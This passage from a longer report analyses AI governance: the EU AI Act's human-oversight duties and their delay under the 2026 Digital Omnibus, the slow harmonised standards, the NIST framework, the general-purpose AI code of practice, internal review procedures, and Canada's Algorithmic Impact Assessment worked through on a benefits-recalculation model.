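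### Human oversight in 2019 and in the Act

According to SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group summarised its first requirement as being that AI systems should enable equitable societies by supporting human agency and fundamental rights, and should "not decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy". Few people would disagree, but this wording doesn't specify who must act. It could apply equally to a marking system, a social network and a satnav.

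The legal version is narrower and easier to enforce. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 14 Human Oversight*). The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article no longer mentions "equitable societies" or "autonomy". Some of the concern about autonomy survives in the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, but neither rule prohibits a system that merely makes its users lazy.

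Article 14 then requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and ignore its output or stop the system. The preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*) adds that the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before putting the system on the market. Where appropriate, these should include built-in limits that the system can't override. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

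Article 14 specifies the harm and who must act much better than New York's hiring law does, and it is backed by a fine. But New York's law at least specified what auditors must calculate. Article 14 sets no measure or threshold for "effectively", so a provider could argue that a clear "override" button is enough, while a regulator might want proof that teachers use it when a mark is wrong. The planted-error test could provide that proof. The Act neither requires the test nor rules it out, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant.

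This was probably sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, since a test that works for 200 essays would make no sense for a queue of travellers. But it made the law depend on other people finishing the standards on time.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

The standards were late. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for systems in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay.

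The Commission first wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. This would have spared companies from having to comply before that support existed, but nobody could be sure of the start date. An opinion piece, IAPP's *Time is of the high-risk essence*, called the resulting timeline "very clunky and uncertain".

Parliament replaced the moving date with fixed ones. It adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

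| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and a duty on staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties to disclose the use of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and exam scoring |
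| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

Many web pages still wrongly list August 2026 as the start date for high-risk duties because they were written before the amendment or copied from pages that were. A page that doesn't mention Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is a poor source for the current dates.

In the amending regulation, the European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the law. It argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. Both problems were real, but public bodies rather than companies were responsible for much of the delay. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have the supporting measures ready in time for the new dates.

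The Omnibus also changed some of the substance. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for anyone. A school that offers staff a useful course probably complies even if some of them learn little from it.

The Act no longer applies directly to AI in industrial machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators also clarified that a feature that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. This narrows the high-risk category, mostly by excluding borderline cases.

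### Critics on both sides

In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Some civil society groups, he adds, saw a retreat from rights they had fought hard for. When the Commission announced the plan, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the step back from rules adopted only a year earlier.

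The effects of the delay will last longer than sixteen months because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to older systems. Before the final vote, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the law permanently.

Under the final text, one lawful sale before the deadline of 2 December 2027 exempts later copies of the same model from the high-risk requirements. A vendor that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting those requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to meet all of them. This gives vendors a good reason to rush products out in the autumn of 2027.

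This exemption has two limits. A significant change to a system's design brings it under the law, and few AI products stay the same for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. So "permanently" describes the worst case, though an employer or job applicant may find it hard to tell whether an update was significant enough to count. The 2024 Act had a similar exemption, and the Omnibus gave companies much longer to use it.

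The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus for the opposite reason. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the main problems are in the law's design. Standards meant to work across healthcare, policing and education may be close to meaningless in some of them. Few outside bodies are competent to assess products that fall under several EU laws. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027.

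Raposo also rejects the idea that complicated rules protect people better, because uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. The civil society organisation The Good Lobby likewise says a delay is not a solution and worries that the rules have become too complicated to work as intended.

Raposo is largely right about the high-risk duties. The Omnibus left the articles on risk management, oversight and robustness unchanged, so the meaning of "effectively" is no clearer to providers than it was in June 2026. She is less fair to the rest of the law, since the new rules on sensitive data and staff training change what people must or may do. She praises the ban on intimate images, however, for closing a real gap.

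Both criticisms can be true, since a delay can leave people unprotected for longer without making the rules any clearer. Which is more serious depends mostly on the standards. If they are ready and usable well before December 2027, the extra time will have solved the problem the legislators named. Otherwise, the fixed dates will leave companies in the same position as in the summer of 2026, and the legislators will have to decide whether to postpone again.

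### Did ethics sideline international law?

Burri argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that loose ethical norms for AI spread among professionals, campaigners and companies until a legislature made them binding domestically. This reverses the usual picture of international law, in which states agree on a treaty and then implement it at home. On this account, international law comes late, if at all, and can only "retrace the law that has already been locked in domestically".

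Burri contrasted the Commission's 2021 proposal with earlier work on ethical principles. Researchers in Britain drew up principles for robots in 2010. The engineers' association IEEE began a broad project on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015, and Burri co-wrote the legal section of its guidelines. Companies and campaign groups soon followed with lists of their own. Meanwhile, governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for seven years, which produced eleven high-level principles and a lot of publicity.

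The first half of the thesis, that ethics passed into domestic law, holds up fairly well for the EU. The Act's preamble cites the expert group's guidelines, and most of the seven requirements have a binding counterpart. But "diffusion" makes the process sound smoother than it was, because the Commission and the negotiators chose which norms to keep, dropped the general duty to follow them, and fitted the rest into a system for checking products. Some of the norms, as Chesterman argues, were already law.

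The second half is harder to judge, because Burri wrote before the Council of Europe's treaty on AI existed. The treaty's timing doesn't fit the thesis neatly. It was adopted on 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, so states were negotiating both texts at once. The treaty's principles, which include dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, also resemble the ethics guidelines at least as closely as the Act does. The ethical norms seem to have passed into international law as well as domestic law.

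Events since then support Burri more. Parts of the Act have applied since February 2025, whereas the treaty was not yet in force in late October 2026. The EU also plans to implement the treaty through the Act, so international law there mostly confirms domestic law, much as Burri predicted.

The remaining cases are countries, such as the United Kingdom, that signed the treaty but have no comparable statute. If the UK ratified the treaty and then passed a general AI law to comply with it, Burri's account would not fit, because the treaty would have come before the domestic law. If the UK ratified it and declared that its existing laws were enough, the account would fit rather well.

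## Filling in the law with technical standards and codes of practice

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but, like Article 14 on human oversight, sets no general threshold or test. A vendor of essay-marking software can't tell from the law whether an average error of 2 points out of 100 is acceptable, or how many essays to test the software on. If the vendor guesses, it may waste money on unnecessary testing or learn from a regulator that it tested too little.

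The EU leaves most of this detail to technical standards for high-risk systems and a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies don't have to follow either, but they have good reasons to.

### How a technical standard gets legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. Two consumer organisations count more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades in ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024). The procedure has five steps:

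1. The Commission requests standards. For AI it did so in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and it revised the request in 2025. The European Files lists ten subjects in the first request, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. A committee writes drafts. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in 2021. Commission officials attend and advise, but they can't vote.
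3. The national bodies collect public comments on each draft, a stage called the enquiry, and then normally hold a formal vote. A company or charity has no vote of its own.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Providers that follow the standard now get a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

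The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not help show that a system is accurate. A provider can also ignore the standards and prove compliance in its own way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its tests were good enough, which most companies would prefer to avoid.

### What is finished and what is late

As of early December 2026, only one AI standard seems to have completed all five steps. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning a provider's procedures for designing, testing and documenting its systems. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July as the date the standard was adopted and 14 October as the date it took legal effect.

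CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A vendor that follows it gets a presumption of conformity that covers how it organises its work, but not whether its software marks essays accurately or fairly.

Counts of published standards overstate progress. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. But the 18 include technical reports, which only provide information, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

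Several of the standards that providers need most were still drafts in mid-2026. The committee sent out its draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment the same month, more than eight months behind schedule, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was more than 15 months behind schedule, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication date as 30 May 2027.

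The high-risk duties for marking systems start on 2 December 2027. The Commission took about three months to give EN 18286 legal effect after its adoption. If the logging standard takes as long, it will have legal effect from early September, leaving vendors three months to adapt their products and little room for another delay.

The drafters had some good excuses. They started work before the law was final. In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. It also ruled out the shortcut of relying on the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, which it judged did not meet the requirements of Article 17.

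In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced a faster procedure, which they called exceptional and temporary. If national bodies support a draft at the enquiry, the committee can skip the formal vote and publish. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters will then deal with any comments in the next version. EN 18286 still had a formal vote. But if a disability group finds a mistake in a later draft that skips the vote, the mistake could have legal effect before anyone corrects it.

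### Certifying an organisation or testing a system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management-system standard*. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits. A *product standard*, by contrast, covers what a system must do and how to test it.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, similarly distinguish two kinds of audit. In a "direct assessment" the auditor tests the system. In an "indirect verification" the company does the testing, and the auditor examines its evidence and procedures. Their framework uses indirect verification, partly because auditors may not be impartial about tests they ran themselves. They work for an audit firm, BABL AI, and they concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

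Suppose the vendor of the marking system has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has set a target that marks should be, on average, within 2 points of the teachers' marks. It tests 1,000 essays. The system marks 900 essays by pupils who speak English at home 1 point too low, and 100 essays by pupils who speak another language at home 6 points too low. The average error is (900 × 1 + 100 × 6) / 1,000, or 1.5 points, so the system meets the target even though the second group loses 5 points more than the first. A manager signs the result, an internal auditor confirms that the test took place, and the certifier finds a complete file.

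ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess effects on individuals and groups, so it should have considered language. But the company decides which risks to accept, and it could record this one as minor because it affects a tenth of the essays. If a product standard required separate results for each group, with a gap of no more than 3 points between them, the system would fail regardless of the company's paperwork.

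The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for a related reason. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concept of risk and in the purpose of a management system. EN 18286 is meant to fix that, but it is still a standard about procedures. Good procedures are useful because a vendor without them may not notice when an update makes its marking worse. A school that wants to know whether the marks are fair should ask for the test results for each group as well as the certificate.

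### The NIST framework

The best-known American document of this kind is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is free and voluntary, and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and what the organisation's policies are. This supports the other three.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them over time.
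- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first and act on them, if necessary by switching the system off.

In the school, the board would govern by making the head of English responsible for the marking system. The school would map the risk by identifying pupils who speak another language at home as a group at risk, measure the gap with the re-marking check, and manage it by suspending the system. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the school can't get its 3-point limit from the framework.

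NIST's framework has legal weight only where a law or contract refers to it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the framework's generative AI version or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

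A legislature that ties a law to an outside framework gives some control over the law to whoever revises the framework. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's document. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A federal revision could therefore change what a company must do to use a defence in Texas, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

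### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and no harmonised standard for them was ready. The AI Act provides for codes of practice to fill this gap. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and around 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment. The experts started in September 2024 and published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. They were much faster than JTC 21, partly because they didn't need national bodies to vote for the text.

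| Chapter | Who it is for | Main commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Providers of general-purpose models | Fill in a standard form describing the model, and give information to companies that build on it |
| Copyright | Providers of general-purpose models | Respect websites' machine-readable refusals when collecting data, and handle complaints |
| Safety and security | Providers of the most capable models | Write a safety framework, test models, report to the AI Office before release, and report serious incidents |

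Under the safety chapter, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision, so the chapter has some of the same weakness as a management-system standard.

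The first list of signatories to the code, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no large Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork, because it will mainly check whether they follow the code. It must also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. These benefits are weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

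### Who decides questions of rights?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the main objection to this system in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, since following a standard is cheaper and safer for a company than interpreting the law. Private committees would then in effect decide how much bias is acceptable. Parliament could not veto their standards, and consumer and rights groups had little experience of the process.

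Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman in 2025. She opened an inquiry that September and recorded the group's concerns that big technology companies prevailed in JTC 21 and that the public could not see its members' interests or its working group's minutes. Even the Commission could not say whom the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them.

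Companies and the public normally have to buy the finished standards, but the EU's Court of Justice has weakened this requirement. It held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286. It does not accept this for drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and says disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

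The Commission's main defence is that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and many of them work in industry. It adds that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

It also points out that other interests take part in standard-setting. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The small-firms body leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, chairs a group on inclusiveness. But ETUC's EU grant averages only €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the environmental group seems to do little more than monitor the AI work.

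According to a committee questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This appears to contradict the complaint, but an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee could settle much of the dispute by publishing its members' affiliations and requiring consultants to name their clients.

Standards bodies do not seem to have worked faster than legislators on the EU's AI rules, though speed is another common argument for using them. The first harmonised AI standard took about three years and five months from the Commission's request, slightly longer than the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. Legislators then amended the Act in eight months.

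If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Parliament and national governments can formally object to a standard after it appears in the Official Journal, but the Commission decides what happens next. These powers are safeguards, though the Commission will find it harder to reject a mediocre standard as December 2027 approaches.

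European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration by the Commission. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to push the standards bodies to be more open. Her inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it leaves open whether private committees should decide these questions at all.

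I think the argument from expertise holds for methods but not for limits. Engineers and statisticians are the best people to decide how many essays a vendor should re-mark and how to calculate the gap between two groups of pupils, but they have no special knowledge of how large a gap those pupils should have to accept. JTC 21 could write the method and leave the limit blank. The Commission or an education ministry would then have to choose a figure, such as 3 points, and defend it in public.

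## Assigning responsibility inside an organisation

A ministry can set a 3-point limit and a standards body can write the method for measuring it, but someone at the company that sells the marking system has to know that the system exists, test it, decide whether it is fit for sale and handle complaints from parents. A public body that buys AI has to do much the same work, which has eight steps.

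| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List every AI system, with its purpose and owner | Do departments report their own systems, or does a central office look for them? | Invoices and complaints mention systems that aren't on the list |
| 2. Sort the systems by risk | Fixed criteria, or each team's judgement? | Almost everything lands in the lowest tier |
| 3. Assess the impact of the riskier ones | Does the project team do this alone or with outsiders? | One paragraph answers several different questions |
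| 4. Review the assessment, with power to stop the project | Central or local reviewers? Advisory or binding? | The reviewers have never stopped or changed anything |
| 5. Get a named person to sign | How senior? | The person who signed can't explain the main risk |
| 6. Monitor the system in use | Which result means switching it off? | Reports show a problem and nobody acts |
| 7. Take complaints | Can the person who answers reverse a decision? | Nobody complains, because nobody knows where to |
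| 8. Audit the whole process periodically | Internal or outside auditor, and how often? | Each audit repeats the findings of the last |

In a small company one person can do several of these jobs, as long as whoever builds a system isn't the only one who reviews it. The order of the jobs is harder to change, because a system has to be on the list before anyone can assess it.

### Inventories that agencies fill in themselves

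Asking departments to report their own systems takes few resources, and they know best what they use, but it also lets them decide what counts as AI. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) says that in the state's first attempt, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported AI that could "directly impact the public". Some agencies may have had nothing to report, but the low number raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous.

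New York City, which makes employers publish audits of their hiring tools, has had similar trouble with its own agencies. In 2023 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI at a sample of city agencies, including the police and the education department. His office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city's technology office had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

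The city made some progress by writing definitions of AI, publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI and setting up a steering committee. But according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), agencies still reported their own tools, and some risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The public had no formal way to raise concerns. A new oversight office, due by June, is supposed to create one, but in the weeks after the follow-up the city had announced little about it beyond six budgeted posts.

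Voluntary risk assessment tends to miss the projects that most need it, because managers who expect a bad result have the most reason to skip it. In its reply to the comptroller, the city said its March report documented a record number of tools. That number could reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and it doesn't show how many tools the report left out. A central office could find some of the missing tools by comparing the list with purchasing records.

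### Who reviews, and can they say no?

A central committee treats similar projects alike, but it can become a bottleneck and may know little about the setting. Local reviewers know the setting, but they may report to the manager who wants the project.

In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. From June 2024, they interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents on selected AI systems. Five of the paper's nine authors work for LVMH, the luxury goods group.

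The company had a charter of AI principles that applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out how to comply. Some teams included fairness in their tests, while others measured only performance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. High-risk projects often had no single route to someone senior, and a unit might deal with an incident after launch without telling the others.

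The paper proposes three layers of responsibility. The group sets minimum practices and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, a central team supplies tools and training, and each unit applies them and reports incidents. This division seems sensible, especially because more than half of the company's AI systems were developed jointly with the group, so one central review could serve many units. However, the framework is a proposal, and the study behind it did not examine code or system data. The paper also recommends prioritising "visibility over control", which leaves unclear who can stop a dangerous project.

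Earlier studies suggest that this power matters. Rakova and colleagues found in 2021 that ethics initiatives operate within a company's existing structures and incentives. In 2023 Ali and colleagues described AI ethics staff who had no formal authority, relied on diplomatic persuasion and took on "personal risk" by raising concerns. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. The company's main difficulties were familiar management problems, such as agreeing common standards across a decentralised organisation and deciding what the audit should cover.

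A committee that makes binding decisions has the authority that these staff lacked, but it may not have enough technical knowledge. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) warn in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that non-technical reviewers who rarely meet the engineers may ban a fixable system, or recommend one whose risks they don't fully understand. The committee should therefore include someone who understands how the system works, and be able to approve a project with conditions. For low-risk systems, advice from a local colleague is probably enough.

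Review also has to continue after launch. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the London think tank Chatham House found that many corporate reviews appeared to focus only on product development, and that their effect on the company was often unclear. It also cites an early audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit, in which six of nine government algorithms failed requirements on matters such as privacy, bias and governance.

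### Canada's questionnaire, worked through

Canada's federal government has made several of the eight steps compulsory. Its rules cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final one, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final results.

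The assessment is a scored questionnaire. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for these measures, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

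Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how this works for a real system. When new information arrives about someone's unemployment benefit, an officer has to recalculate the claim, and the department receives about 300,000 of these tasks a year. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the claims predicted to stay unchanged and give officers more time for the others. In the worst case, the model marks a claim as "no change" when the person is owed money.

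The system scored 30 risk points:

| Subject of the questions | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Consequence of not using the system | 2 |
| Type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |
| Partial automation | 2 |
| How long effects last and whether they are reversible | 2 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment | 5 |
| Personal data: use, security, control and collection | 10 |
| Several data sources and links to other IT systems | 8 |

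It also earned 29 points for reducing risk, for example by keeping an audit trail and letting officers override the model. That was too few for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the system at Level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but 30 points would still fall within Level I today, at 18% of the current maximum.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table compares the lowest and highest levels in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

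| Duty | Level I | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | None | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice to the public | None | A notice wherever people use the service, plus published documentation |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | A person must make the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |
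| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Peer review and public notice start at Level II. Compulsory training courses and approval by the department's most senior official start at Level III. At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor results, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for all these requirements. This official is a good choice for a named sign-off, because the person who wants the benefits of automation also has to answer for its risks.

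### How far to trust the score

The benefits system received 8 points for using several data sources and connecting to other software, but only 5 for all its effects on people and the environment. So the score partly measures how complicated the IT is. A simple system that makes harmful decisions could score lower than a harmless one with many connections.

The department's answers also needed sceptical review. Six of them are the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including the answer explaining why the system would have little effect on people's rights. The department said that the system would connect to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but it also claimed a point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections. A peer reviewer would probably have noticed these problems, but Level I requires no peer review.

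According to the form, the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", which is ambiguous. If it means that one in ten of the claims marked "no change" is wrong, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 mistakes, and some of the claimants would be owed money. The department planned random manual checks and promised to recalculate a claim if the claimant asked. But claimants may not know to ask, because Level I requires no notice.

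Two of the scoring rules can also produce odd results. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes a project look safer. A single point can also decide whether a project gets the 15% deduction. A project with 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, is at Level II and needs peer review if it has 61 points for reducing risk. With 62, the deduction lowers its score to 40.8, or 24%, and it does not need peer review.

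Canada's questionnaire is still better than a voluntary form that nobody publishes. Outsiders can find these weaknesses only because the department had to post its answers. The government has also improved the questions. In *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, which is the main danger in the benefits case.

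### Five explanations for the gap

Schiff and colleagues tried to explain why companies that had adopted principles so often failed to act on them. They offer five explanations, which overlap:

1. AI affects people in more ways than engineers usually consider. Teams look at bias or privacy in one product and miss effects on relationships, jobs or politics that build up across many products.
2. Responsibility is spread over many people. Engineers expect managers or lawyers to handle social questions, while managers concentrate on revenue.
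3. Disciplines talk past each other. An engineer may reduce fairness to one formula, and a social scientist may propose reforms that no engineer could carry out.
4. There are too many tools, with too little evidence about which ones work.
5. Companies separate technical staff from the people who think about wider effects, so neither group learns from the other.

The paper treats a company as a group of people with competing aims, some of whom sincerely want to behave well, and rejects the simpler explanation that companies are just pretending. This is a reasonable starting point for designing a procedure, though the paper concedes that some companies may be just pretending.

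Schiff and colleagues recommend impact assessments that meet six criteria. An assessment should cover many kinds of effect, lead to specific actions by named people, adapt to different systems and continue throughout a system's life. It should also come with clear guidance and involve the people the system may affect. They want teams to predict effects and also measure them after launch. Their main example is IEEE 7010, a well-being standard that some of them helped to write. Their case study on restoring forests illustrates the approach but does not test whether it works.

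Canada's tool meets most of these criteria on paper. It covers a wide range of effects, assigns duties to a named official and requires regular updates. It is weakest on participation. Questions about consultation are worth only 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk, so a department could earn the whole deduction without consulting anyone. The benefits project had consulted colleagues in government but no outside groups.

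### What developers do with legal requirements

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a small experiment in which eight employees of an AI startup spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act in November 2025. The startup already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its products were not high-risk, so most of the exercise was voluntary preparation.

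The developers welcomed some of the requirements because they already wanted the same thing. The Act's logging rule, for instance, matched their plan to install a tool for tracing errors that customers reported. They already met other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with AI. But they saw technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as a lot of work for little benefit.

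Developers' views of a requirement depended mostly on who seemed to benefit from it. They cared about requirements that helped users or themselves, and saw those that mainly helped auditors as box-ticking. After the workshop, one participant described governance as "less like a necessary evil". Even so, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

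The study covered one team in one company, and the first author was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite in their answers. An outside researcher helped run the session, which reduces this problem somewhat. The paper gives good reason to explain a rule's purpose to engineers and to combine compliance with work they already want to do. But an organisation can't let the team's enthusiasm decide which rules it follows. An inspector needs the documents that the developers valued least, so someone else should have the time and the duty to produce them.

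### Is "gap" the wrong picture?

Most of this research assumes that an organisation has a principle and then fails to put it into practice. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) argues instead that a principle such as privacy has no settled meaning for people to apply. People work out what it requires as they choose data, define categories and deal with particular users, and those choices change how they understand the principle.

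The evidence comes from 14 interviews between October 2025 and February 2026 with people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking. The choice of field strengthens the argument because nearly everyone in it wants to stop exploitation, whereas in an ordinary company, profit could explain why people neglect their principles.

They still disagreed sharply about privacy. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be victims. Because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, the chatbot has no accounts, collects no internet addresses and resets after two hours without activity. Another interviewee, an investigator, combined data from many sources to find hidden exploitation, and felt that protecting data "at all costs" got in the way. Telling both to respect privacy would not settle the disagreement, because a digital trace that could expose a victim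 to harm could also help an investigator find one.

Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis came to a similar view in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), after fieldwork with three AI startups. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that Ruster and Davis describe principles and practices as "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving". On this account, more training and tools won't close the gap, because they depend on somebody already knowing what the principle means.

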